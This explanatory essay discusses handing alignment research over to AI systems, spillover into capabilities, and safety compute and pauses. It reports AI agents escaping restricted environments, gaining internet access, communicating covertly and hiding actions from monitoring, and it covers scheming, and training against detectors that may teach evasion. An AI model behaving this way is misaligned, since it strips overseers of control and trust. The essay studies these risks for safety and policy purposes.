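To take over the research, AI systems would have to be aligned well enough that they don't scheme or seek power, they let the right people correct them or shut them down, and they try their hardest on work that nobody can check. Redwood Research's rough target is that handing the work to them should be as acceptable as handing it to a varied group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. This has to remain true while thousands of copies do the equivalent of decades of research and influence each other's thinking, which could spread one bad idea to all of them.

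The proposal assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, because tests of behaviour mean little if the system is acting. Given that assumption, Redwood Research suggests several kinds of test:

- **Known answers.** Testers give the system a research problem whose solution it can't have read. Some safety organisations have unpublished conceptual research that would suit this.
- **Trial work.** The system does real safety research, starting with projects where failure wouldn't be dangerous.
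- **Traps.** Testers give it an easy chance to cheat and see whether it takes it.
- **Weaker supervision.** Developers train several versions, vary how well people supervise them and how long the tasks are, and measure how behaviour changes. They can then estimate how a system would behave on tasks that people can't supervise at all.

A rehearsal for the hand-off could be long. If a system would have five months to work after the hand-off, developers could first give it one month on a practice project. At 50 times human speed, the system would do about four years of human work in that month. If it behaved well, developers would have to assume that this would continue for a period only five times as long as the rehearsal.

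Some projects are almost as hard to check as to do, so people might need years to grade the result. Redwood Research thinks these tests would give developers useful information but not great confidence, and that a company trying to do it all in a few months would probably do it badly.

### Why it would hand over to a barely capable system

Redwood Research would hand the research over to a system only slightly above the minimum capability needed, rather than a wiser and more capable one, mainly because it expects less capable systems to be less likely to scheme. Less capable systems are also easier to supervise and to keep under control during testing, and a thief or a corrupt employee could do less harm with one.

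A more capable system would work faster, but speed is probably not the constraint. A year of human research would take 18 days at 20 times human speed and less than a day at 500 times. Both are short compared with the months people would spend preparing the hand-off. The first system could also study whether to build a more capable one, and would have more time to do so than people would.

The minimum capability needed for hand-off may turn out to be dangerously high. If the research required an AI system to learn from very little data as well as the best people do, the same ability could make it far better than people in every field where data is plentiful. Redwood Research guesses, without much confidence, that the research doesn't require this. It also worries that companies will keep making systems more capable while putting off preparation for hand-off, because hand-off sounds more frightening.

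The systems would also need time after the hand-off. If they had to spend as much effort on keeping their successors safe as on improving capabilities, a two-month step would take four months. The company would then need a two-month lead over its rivals to avoid falling behind. Redwood Research puts the chance of success above 90% given a good start and a lead of about a month. This is a personal estimate, and most of the difficulty is getting the good start.

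### Each generation certifies the next

In an iterated hand-off, people test the first system, and each system then does most of the testing of its successor. After a few generations, people may be unable to follow the evidence, and would then trust the latest system because they trusted the first. Each step is sound only if the older system is honest, can find the newer one's faults, and tests it in situations like those in which it will be used.

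Suppose the chain has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being sound, and that the steps are independent. The chance that all ten are sound is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so four chains in ten contain at least one bad step. For the whole chain to have a 95% chance, each step would need about 99.5%.

Later systems might repair earlier mistakes. If they corrected half of all bad steps before any lasting harm, the chance of a good outcome would rise to 78%, or to 95% if they corrected nine in ten.

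When generations of AI systems share errors, the whole chain of work can be more likely to hold for the same reliability per step. Suppose there is a 4% chance that one flaw ruins every step, perhaps because all the systems inherit the same mistaken test for scheming. If each step still has a 95% chance of being sound overall, a ten-step chain holds 86% of the time, compared with 60% if errors were independent, because the failures tend to occur together in the same few chains. But later systems are least likely to notice a shared flaw, just as ten studies based on one false theory can all be wrong together.

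| Assumption | Chance that the chain ends well |
|---|---|
| Ten independent steps, no repair | 60% |
| Twenty independent steps, no repair | 36% |
| Ten independent steps, half of bad steps repaired | 78% |
| Ten independent steps, nine in ten repaired | 95% |
| Ten steps with a 4% chance of a shared flaw, no repair | 86% |
| The same, with nine in ten of the other failures repaired | 95% |

In the last two rows, no amount of ordinary repair can raise the chance above 96%. Removing the shared flaw would require someone or something without it, such as people or a differently trained AI system.

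None of these figures is a forecast, since nobody knows how many steps a chain would need or how reliable each would be. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI systems would correct the errors that arise along the way. Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. Each new generation nudges the ball, and it rolls back to the middle if the systems have time to find and fix what went wrong. Redwood Research hopes for a similar "Basin of Good Deference", where systems are aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so. It is fairly confident that something like this exists but doesn't know how hard it would be to reach.

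Cotton-Barratt is more cautious about starting points. Developers may find it hard to be confident that their first system is inside the basin, and he warns that the old alignment techniques could stop working with any new generation. He thinks developers would nearly have solved the problem if AI systems could do conceptual alignment research well, because those systems could then work out how far to trust the techniques. This solution relies heavily on conceptual research, which is the kind people find hardest to check.

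### Do people need an aligned AI to align AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Clymer with a sharper version of Leahy and colleagues' "ordering error" objection. He argued that developers can train an AI system to solve problems when they can recognise a solution. If people can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, they will train the system to find arguments that exploit the flaws in their judgement.

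He asked Clymer to imagine a charity that wrongly believes advanced AI is decades away. Whenever the charity runs an essay contest to find its mistakes, its judges give the prize to someone who says there is even less to worry about. He asked how that charity could train an AI system to tell it that it was wrong.

In reply, Clymer proposed training the system on how careful people change their minds, rather than on what they currently believe. If it responds to new evidence as sensibly as they do, it should eventually reach the conclusions they would have reached with much more time. He suggested taking small steps, in which a system that can reproduce three months of a good researcher's work would build one that can reproduce six months, and so on. Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could build such an imitation of him without it becoming dangerous. Clymer agreed that the imitation might become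 dangerous by default and said that preventing this is the main problem people have to solve themselves.

The remaining problem is smaller but still hard. Another commenter noted that when developers detect scheming and train against it, they may only make the model better at scheming. One response is to keep a detector out of training and use it only to choose between training methods. Suppose half of all methods produce a schemer, and the detector catches 80% of schemers and never flags an honest model. If developers try methods until a model passes, the chance that it is scheming falls from 50% to 17%. If they instead train every model until it passes, and this removes only the signs of scheming, the chance stays at 50%. A 17% chance is still much too high, and developers who design each new method after seeing the last result may gradually arrive at methods that produce schemers the detector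 misses.

Supporters can also reply that the first system only has to be trustworthy at research. Leike's minimum viable product needn't be a system that people would trust with an army. This is a good answer for assistance and delegation, where people can use a proof or an experiment without trusting whoever produced it. It is weaker for hand-off, because one of the research tasks is then to decide whether the next system is safe, and people would be relying on the first system's honesty and judgement in a decision they can't check. The objection shows that people have to establish the first system's motives by some means other than its own research, though it doesn't prove that the plan is impossible.

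### The case that the plan is reckless

Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, says OpenAI and Anthropic plan to have less human oversight of their next models, even after AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Both companies want AI systems to do most of the work of developing better AI within about two years, with people eventually left to read AI-written reports on AI-run experiments.

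Critics can make a strong case against handing the research over. The companies would be giving AI systems the one job in which people might never discover a failure. They already know that models can recognise some tests, and that training may teach a model to hide misconduct. They would be deciding under competitive pressure, with a financial interest in judging the system ready. If they were wrong, the mistake might be irreversible, and most of the people it harmed would have had no say in the decision.

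Some of the plan's supporters concede much of this. Redwood Research says a rushed hand-off carries huge risks and buying more time would be far better. It also accepts that handing over might become the best remaining choice as time runs out, even if it were extremely dangerous. A reply from Redwood under Kokotajlo's post went further, saying it could be right to hand off trust despite a serious chance that the systems were scheming, if the alternatives were worse. Kokotajlo answered, "Don't normalize handing off trust to untrustworthy AIs!"

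*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, calls it a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and supports laws against doing so. It defends using AI to speed up research while people stay in charge, and says many critics fail to distinguish between the two.

The charge of recklessness seems much stronger against handing research over to AI systems than against supervised research, although supervised research can turn into hand-off as the volume grows. A single company in a race may be right that the alternatives are worse. That defence is less convincing from the companies collectively, because they partly control how fast they race.

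A company could reduce the damage from a mistaken hand-off by keeping the ability to reverse it. To do that, its researchers would have to keep doing some difficult work themselves, since reading an AI system's proposals doesn't maintain the skill of producing them. This would look wasteful while the AI systems were performing well.

### Whether developers have published criteria

It isn't clear that any developer has published criteria for handing research over to AI systems. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it might be about to reach this threshold. But the threshold concerns how much AI speeds up progress, so a company could reach it while people still checked the important results. OpenAI has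 promised to slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable, but that promise doesn't set a standard for trusting an AI system to work without supervision.

Outsiders would also find it hard to tell how close a company was. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no AI system disclosed by its developer sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They add that the leading companies don't systematically report how much research they have automated, how much computing power AI-directed experiments use, or how many improvements come from AI systems' ideas.

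In October 2026 a group including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark called on governments to require some of this information. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they want auditors inside the companies and compulsory reports on several measures, including the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. Such a rule would probably require a company to disclose that it had let one model decide whether the next was safe.

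## Does the same work speed up AI capabilities?

Much of the work that speeds up safety research also speeds up capabilities research. An agent that can retrain a model to be more honest can also retrain it to write better code, and a model that does what its users want is a better product. This *spillover* matters because safety research has to speed up more than capabilities research to finish in time, so a tool that helps both can leave less time for safety than there was without it. Nobody has measured the total spillover, and people still disagree about the best-documented case, a training method that uses human feedback.

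Safety research can speed up capabilities in three ways. Research agents built for safety can work on capabilities instead. Alignment methods can make models more useful, which brings in customers and money. Evidence that a model is safe can let a company release it sooner, or use it sooner for its own research.

### Agents that can train for either purpose

*Post-training* is the training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. It includes both alignment training and training in skills such as coding. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do post-training on their own. For each task, an agent had ten hours on one chip to raise a small model's score on one benchmark. The model had no post-training, and the agent had internet access but no starter code or data. Pairing four models with seven benchmarks gave 28 tasks,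 on subjects from competition mathematics to health advice.

The models' weighted average score across the benchmarks was 7.5% before post-training and 51.1% after their own developers post-trained them. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, raised the score only to 9.9%. By March 2026, agents running on Opus 4.6 had reached 23.2%. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own system. The share of the gap that agents could close rose from about 5% to more than 65% in a little over a year.

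Some of the early progress was less impressive than it looks. Models without post-training often lose marks for answering in the wrong format, and showing them a few worked examples raises their score to 18.1% without any training. The developers' versions also have to perform well on many tasks, while each agent prepared its model for a single test. This helps explain how one agent reached 89% at function calling (writing exact instructions for other software) with a Google model whose official version scored 67%. But format alone can't easily explain the scores of 36% and 39%.

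The set-up is very similar to that of Anthropic's August study, in which agents retrained small models to behave better. Those agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 32.9% on PostTrainBench. To move such an agent from safety to capabilities work, a company mostly has to change the score the agent is trying to raise.

The software around the agent is just as easy to reuse. *TrainExplorer* describes a system that searches a library of more than 300 papers for training strategies, then changes one part of the procedure at a time to identify which change helped. With this software, GLM-5.2's score rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, overtaking GPT-5.6 Sol's. GLM-5.2 also switched to a different training strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% when it ran in Claude Code. An agent trying to reduce sycophancy would benefit from the same features, since the agents in Anthropic's April study also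 tended to settle on similar ideas.

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ready-made tools for planning, preparing data, training, testing and keeping records. GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1% to 19.6%. Luck may account for some of GPT-5.4's small gain, because Rank and colleagues had measured the model at 20.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs.

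### The case of human feedback

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI's alignment team applied it to the language model GPT-3, with the help of about 40 contractors:

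1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each request. The team trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these rankings.
3. The first model answered new requests, the reward model scored its answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

The contractors preferred answers from a small model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. When the team trained the full-sized GPT-3 the same way, contractors preferred the result to the original 85% of the time. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, the retrained model made things up about half as often as the original (21% compared with 41%). The final stage of training took less than 2% of the computation used to train the original.

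Ouyang and colleagues, an alignment team, concluded that investing more in alignment methods like theirs was then a more cost-effective way to improve a product than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought.

RLHF also made the model worse on some standard language tests. Researchers call this kind of loss an *alignment tax*, and the team removed most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. They wanted the tax to be low because companies may not adopt a method that makes their models much worse. *The case for a negative alignment tax* favours methods that make a model more useful as well as safer. Companies would be glad to use such methods, but because the methods make models more useful, they would also speed up AI capabilities.

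Some alignment methods do not make a model more useful. The winning methods in Anthropic's August study, for example, left models somewhat worse at following instructions.

It's also debatable whether RLHF made models more capable or only easier to use. A contributor to the online discussion *Alignment and capabilities* notes that if "capabilities" means anything that makes an AI system more useful or desirable, then alignment research is a kind of capabilities research. The distinction between capability and ease of use is worth keeping, but a product that is only easier to use still earns money that its developer can spend on chips.

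#### The dispute over ChatGPT

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. People who worry that safety research speeds up capabilities often blame RLHF for this success and for the investment that followed.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. A commenter replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment.

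Each side cited a comparison. OpenAI had sold two closely related models, one trained on highly rated answers without reinforcement learning and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the later model was only modestly better. He gave more credit to ChatGPT's chat interface, to how easily people could try it, and to progress since GPT-3 that the public hadn't noticed. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which outsiders guessed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. It had behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable".

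Neither comparison is conclusive, because OpenAI's two models may have differed in other ways, such as their training data, and the claim about Bing's training was a guess.

The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. The critic put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that this might bring human-level AI one or two weeks closer, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought the new money would be perhaps three to five times as effective as average AI spending, because more of it would go directly to advanced AI. If the effect grows in proportion, the extra money would bring human-level AI three to ten weeks closer. These are informed guesses, since nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone without ChatGPT.

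They also disagreed about whether RLHF would have arrived anyway. Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good even without the earlier safety work. The critic answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have held back if someone had convinced him that the method would speed up AI.

If other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, the early safety researchers did little to speed up capabilities, but they also deserve less credit for the safety benefits. RLHF did benefit safety by giving researchers a working method to study and improve, and Ouyang and colleagues call it a building block for several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. This history shows that alignment research can make AI systems far more useful very cheaply, but it doesn't show that avoiding the research would have delayed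 capabilities much.

### When evidence of safety speeds up release

Companies delay some models because they aren't sure the models are safe, as OpenAI did when it held back a training run after the attack on Hugging Face. Better control methods can therefore let capabilities work go ahead sooner. They are partly meant to do this, since safety research also needs access to capable models.

Making a model safer can increase the risk to the public if it leads a company to release the model. Suppose a company withholds a model because it believes that releasing it would carry a 4% chance of a serious accident. New safety work cuts the chance to 1%, so the company releases the model, and the public's risk from it rises from zero to 1%. The company gets the profits while other people bear much of the risk, so it may accept a risk that the public wouldn't.

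The effect of safety work on the public's risk depends heavily on what would happen without it. If a rival was about to release a similar model with a 4% risk, and customers choose the safer model instead, the same work reduces that risk. The safety evidence also has to be right, since misleading evidence can speed up the release of a dangerous model without making it safer.

### When a shared tool leaves less time

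The earlier example had ten years of safety research to finish in a three-year window. If AI makes that research go 4.6 times as fast but hasn't yet sped up capabilities, the work takes about 26 months, which leaves ten months to spare.

A new research agent then raises the safety speed-up to 6 and the capabilities speed-up to 1.5. The programme now takes 20 months, but the window has shrunk to 24 months, so the spare time falls from ten months to four even though safety research is faster.

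This happens because safety research gained 30% and capabilities research gained 50%. With the safety speed-up *s* and the capabilities speed-up *c* on one side, the earlier condition for fitting the window becomes

*s* / *c* ≥ *W* / *T*

where *W* is the ten years of work and *T* the three-year window. A tool raises the left-hand side, and so helps, only if it increases safety speed by the larger proportion.

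| Situation | Safety speed-up | Capabilities speed-up | Programme | Window | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new agent | 4.6 | 1 | 26 months | 36 months | 10 months |
| With the new agent | 6 | 1.5 | 20 months | 24 months | 4 months |
| Both speeds rise by half | 6.9 | 1.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 7 months |
| Less spillover | 6 | 1.1 | 20 months | 33 months | 13 months |

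If both speeds rise by half, the programme takes up the same share of the window, but the window is shorter, so fewer months are left over for mistakes. To keep all ten spare months with capabilities moving 1.5 times as fast, the safety speed-up would have to reach about 8.5.

Researchers sometimes defend a project by saying it helps alignment more than capabilities. For this defence to work, the project must help the whole safety programme more than it helps capabilities, not just the part it speeds up. In the version where AI systems do 80% of the work, a tool that let them finish their share instantly would save only about two months, and a 6% increase in the speed of capabilities research would cancel that gain. Lost months are hardest to make up when experiments must be run one after another.

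The comparison also assumes that capabilities researchers would never have got the agent otherwise. If they would have built it six months later and shared it with the safety team, the programme would have finished with about four and a half months to spare, so building the agent early reduces that margin by less than three weeks. Much of the argument about spillover depends on how soon somebody else would have done the same thing.

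### Whether capabilities research is easier to automate

Spillover is more worrying because there are good reasons to expect agents to be naturally better at capabilities research than at safety research. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that people can ultimately judge capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue, but have to rely on their own fallible judgement for alignment. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. Capabilities research may therefore be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. Carlsmith replied that this was "very possible" and that it made restraint on capabilities, including through laws, more important.

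His main reason for optimism is still that evaluation difficulties slow both kinds of research, and recent experiments give this some support. On PostTrainBench's competition mathematics, where every answer is either right or wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol got its models to 7.5%, compared with 29.2% for the developers' versions, so a clear score evidently doesn't make a problem easy. In Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluation, the paper on an ordinary machine-learning problem did even worse than the one on AI personas.

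Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring. A company can restart a training run ruined by a flawed method, but a flawed safety case might let a catastrophe happen. Companies may also automate capabilities research first and solve the harder problems of evaluation only when little time is left. Or they may train AI systems on tasks with clear scores until the systems become good at everything else, which could require much more powerful systems that are more likely to scheme.

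It seems at least as important that a capabilities team can produce a better model while ignoring the problems it can't score. Safety research has to include the overall safety assessment and the other fuzzy tasks that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes. Difficulty of evaluation could therefore slow safety research more than capabilities research, even if it affected each task equally.

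*Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* suggests that failing to align the first automated researchers could give everyone more time to prepare, because developers may catch them misbehaving, find them useless and have to wait. This could happen if the agents are unreliable at everything. But an agent that nobody trusts to judge a safety argument could still be very useful for speeding up training code, because a company can measure the speedup.

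### Which research to speed up

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of *differential technological development* is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce danger. For automated research, this means favouring work that raises *s* by a larger proportion than *c*.

Cotton-Barratt thinks automating empirical alignment research doesn't need a special push, because it requires much the same abilities as automating capabilities research, and companies will develop those anyway. He would rather prepare for AI research agents by working out what they should measure and which metrics they should try to improve. For example, people could develop a good measure of honesty before thousands of agents start working to raise the score.

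He is more favourable to speeding up the automation of conceptual research, though he calls it "somewhat fraught" because it could also contribute to dangerous technologies. People could collect good examples of conceptual work for training, build software that helps existing models do it better, and design benchmarks to measure it. Even a good idea for a benchmark could help.

It may be hard to confine this effort to safety. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb their chemical signals, about one millisecond and about ten. If one of the experiments was measuring something else, such as how fast the chemical leaves the gap between cells, repeating them wouldn't explain the difference, and somebody would have to think of that possibility. Ordinary science often needs this kind of thinking, so companies have a commercial reason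 to build AI systems that are good at it, and capabilities researchers would benefit too.

Carlsmith agrees about the commercial pressure but expects it to help less with questions closer to philosophy, where no experiment can show who is right. Those questions seem the best candidates for extra effort, because companies have less reason to work on them and an overall safety assessment depends on some of them.

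He also doubts that safety researchers should hold back much for fear of spillover. In his view, companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers can add only a little, and a real benefit to safety would easily outweigh that addition. People can also focus on using AI labour well once it exists, rather than on making it arrive sooner. Christiano made a similar argument about RLHF, on the grounds that safety researchers were few and weren't trying to speed up AI.

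These arguments are fairly convincing for a small outside group. They are weaker for the safety team at a leading company, which may run thousands of agents and share its code with the capabilities team. A useful tool could then take only days to reach the people best able to exploit it.

### Ways to limit the spillover

Choosing tasks carefully is probably the easiest way to limit how much safety work speeds up capabilities. Catching sabotage in an agent's logs, for example, advances capabilities less than building a better general research agent. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* recommends working on benchmarks for honesty and other aspects of alignment, provided the benchmarks hold up against agents that try to exploit them. Some alignment methods may also be too inefficient for commercial use but still teach researchers something.

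Benchmarks can also speed up capabilities research. Rank and colleagues hoped that PostTrainBench would help people track the automation of AI research and study its risks. Within months, other teams were building systems to raise the score, and *TrainExplorer* presents this work as progress towards recursive self-improvement. Those teams might have chosen another target without PostTrainBench, but its public score gave them a convenient one.

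A developer can also restrict who gets a tool. Ouyang and colleagues discuss keeping a model on the company's servers so the company can limit uses, watch for misuse and cut off customers who break the rules. They warn that this reduces transparency and concentrates power. Restricting access can also obstruct safety research, as when Kirgis and colleagues had to leave Fable 5 out of their tests.

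Restricting the strongest models may not be enough, because good software let GLM-5.2 overtake a stronger model at post-training. Keeping a tool secret also doesn't stop it from speeding up capabilities work inside the company that built it. In the example, the new agent would leave 13 months to spare if the capabilities speed-up stayed at 1.1. To keep it there, the company would have to withhold the agent from its own capabilities researchers, who would have strong commercial reasons to ask for it.

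A company could also reserve computing power for safety. If the chips come out of the capabilities budget, this speeds up safety research and slows capabilities research. If moving some chips raised the safety speed-up in the example from 6 to 7 and cut the capabilities speed-up from 1.5 to 1.25, the spare time would go from four months to almost 12. But a reserved budget only controls where experiments run. If the safety team discovers a better way to train models, the capabilities team can use it on its own chips right away.

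If a company can't keep its capabilities researchers from using a tool, it can still slow them down directly. In the example, pausing capabilities work for six months during the window, while safety research continued, would restore the six months that the new agent took away. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's case for a pause that outsiders could verify. Verification matters because a company that paused alone would lengthen the window only for its own models.

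## Will enough computing power, staff and time go to safety?

Published figures suggest that safety research gets a small share of the leading AI companies' computing power. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear to have published no comparable figure. OpenAI has moved more staff to safety and paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, but only for two weeks and then 11 days. Several company leaders want a longer slowdown, though none appears to have started one alone.

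### What able AI researchers would still need

Carlsmith treats a shortage of resources as a separate way the plan could fail. A company could have AI systems that do excellent alignment research and still not give them enough chips, staff or attention from its leaders. It could also neglect the tedious work of turning a capable system into a good alignment researcher. He considers these failures extremely serious, and his only answer is that people have to make the investment.

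Computing power limits how many experiments agents can run, and on which models. The agents in Anthropic's August study tried many methods quickly because they were training small models. To learn whether the same methods work on the largest models, researchers need chips that could otherwise train the next product.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30% of computing power and 40% of headcount. By that measure, losing 30% of a team's computing power would be about as bad as losing 40% of its staff. A safety team with plenty of agents but little computing power would therefore be short of something researchers value highly.

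Somebody also has to check the results. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Agents doing safety work may already far outnumber the people able to check it. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Safety accounted for 12% of the computing power Anthropic used for research done by AI. If 12% of the agents were doing safety work, that would be 3,600 agents, or six times Transformer's figure for full-time safety researchers across the whole field in 2025. The comparison is rough because some agents use much more computing power than others and the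 two Anthropic figures come from different months.

Good examples of alignment research are scarce too. The field is young, and Carlsmith notes that it has few experts who could give feedback on an AI system's work. *TASTE*, the test of models' research judgement, had only 92 pairs of proposals. Most of the people who could write more examples should also be checking agents' results, so time spent on one job leaves less for the other.

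### What became of OpenAI's 20%

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. No other leading company had made such a specific public promise to safety research.

The team doesn't seem to have received it. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it.

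Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount it promised would have been a shrinking share of its computing power. The promise covered 20% of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's computing power had since grown tenfold, that amount would now be 2% of the total. OpenAI also never published how much the team used, so outsiders had to rely on people willing to talk to reporters.

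### What the companies report now

Anthropic's 6% is the clearest current figure, and it is probably a little low. Soni reports that Anthropic classified work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. But the figure covers a single week, Anthropic measured it, and METR never completed its planned check of how the company divides its chips.

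Because safety's share of computing power is so small, Anthropic could double it from 6% to 12% without taking much from capabilities. If the other 94% all goes to capabilities research, that research would lose about 6% of its chips. Research speed rarely rises in proportion to the number of chips. In the earlier example, a new research agent left safety researchers four months to spare. If speed rises with the square root of computing power, doubling their chips would leave them more than ten. The gain would be much smaller if the team was mainly waiting for people to check results.

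The best figures for OpenAI are about staff. The time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Some of this came from new hires and the rest from researchers who moved from other work. Growth picked up after the attack on Hugging Face. The increase is substantial, but these figures don't show what share of OpenAI's research staff works on safety.

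OpenAI has also published a 20% figure that is easy to confuse with the 2023 promise. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes the extra computing power that the company's new monitoring requires. Monitoring is an important part of control, but monitoring an agent as it writes training code only makes that agent safer to use. It isn't research into how to align the agent's successor.

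Public funding for safety research is small compared with what one AI company spends on agents for its own staff. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for outside researchers, and other funders have joined since. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. At that rate, the project's launch budget of roughly $20 million would pay for a year of agent use by about 33 researchers. Public money can still support work that companies neglect, such as theory that needs little computing power.

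### How slowing down lengthens the window

Time can make up for some of these shortages. Take the earlier programme that needs 26 months when the window lasts only 18. Different kinds of slowdown change the result by very different amounts:

| What developers do | Window closes | Programme finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | Month 18 | Month 26 | 8 months late |
| Everyone pauses capabilities work for a year | Month 30 | Month 26 | 4 months early |
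| Everyone halves the pace of capabilities for a year | Month 24 | Month 26 | 2 months late |
| Everyone pauses for a year, and safety research stops too | Month 30 | Month 38 | 8 months late |
| The leader pauses alone for a year, with a rival four months behind | Month 22 | Month 26 | 4 months late |

Pausing capabilities work for a year adds a year to the window if every leading developer joins, but the extra time only helps if safety research continues. Halving the pace for a year adds six months.

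A company that pauses alone gains only as much time as its lead over the next developer. In the last row, the rival reaches the dangerous level of capability in month 22, whatever the leader does. The leader could share its unfinished safety research, but the rival would have to be willing to use it.

Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 for much the same reason. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The last row of the table partly supports this, since a long pause by a company with a short lead achieves little. But several companies with similar capabilities could all reason this way, in which case none would pause.

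A pause also achieves less if researchers move their chips to other capabilities work, as happened when OpenAI restricted Astra in August. OpenAI concluded that chips stay valuable under new controls and that researchers will find other uses for them. If those uses advanced capabilities half as fast as the paused work would have, a year's pause would delay capabilities by six months.

### The pauses of 2026

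OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July the company shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. Some research continued during the two-week pause, and most of the experiments on Astra-class models tested the new safety and security measures. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

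In mid-August Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to Constantin. By the end of the month it had partly changed course, announcing that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and would suspend its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents had found ways to escape, reach the live internet and communicate with each other when OpenAI meant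 to keep them apart.

This was a good use of 11 days, and an example of AI systems doing useful control work. The company made its computers more secure, which helps to prolong the window, but 11 days is too short for most research into whether those models are aligned. The September pause also covered internal use of OpenAI's frontier models. Unless the company made exceptions, its safety researchers lost access to their most capable AI assistants for as long as the capabilities researchers did.

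The two pauses left it unclear how secure the systems are. In October, METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

### From pauses to rules

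A pause after an incident gives safety researchers time only once something has gone wrong. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce a safety case before continuing frontier training. By November, it had introduced safety cases itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company also trains its frontier models without live internet access and has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It says the new requirements slow releases.

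Slower releases don't necessarily lengthen the window, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. OpenAI's review before internal use matters more because it could delay that step. The time gained will depend on how often the reviewers refuse approval. They also have to judge the kind of overall safety assessment that people find hardest to check.

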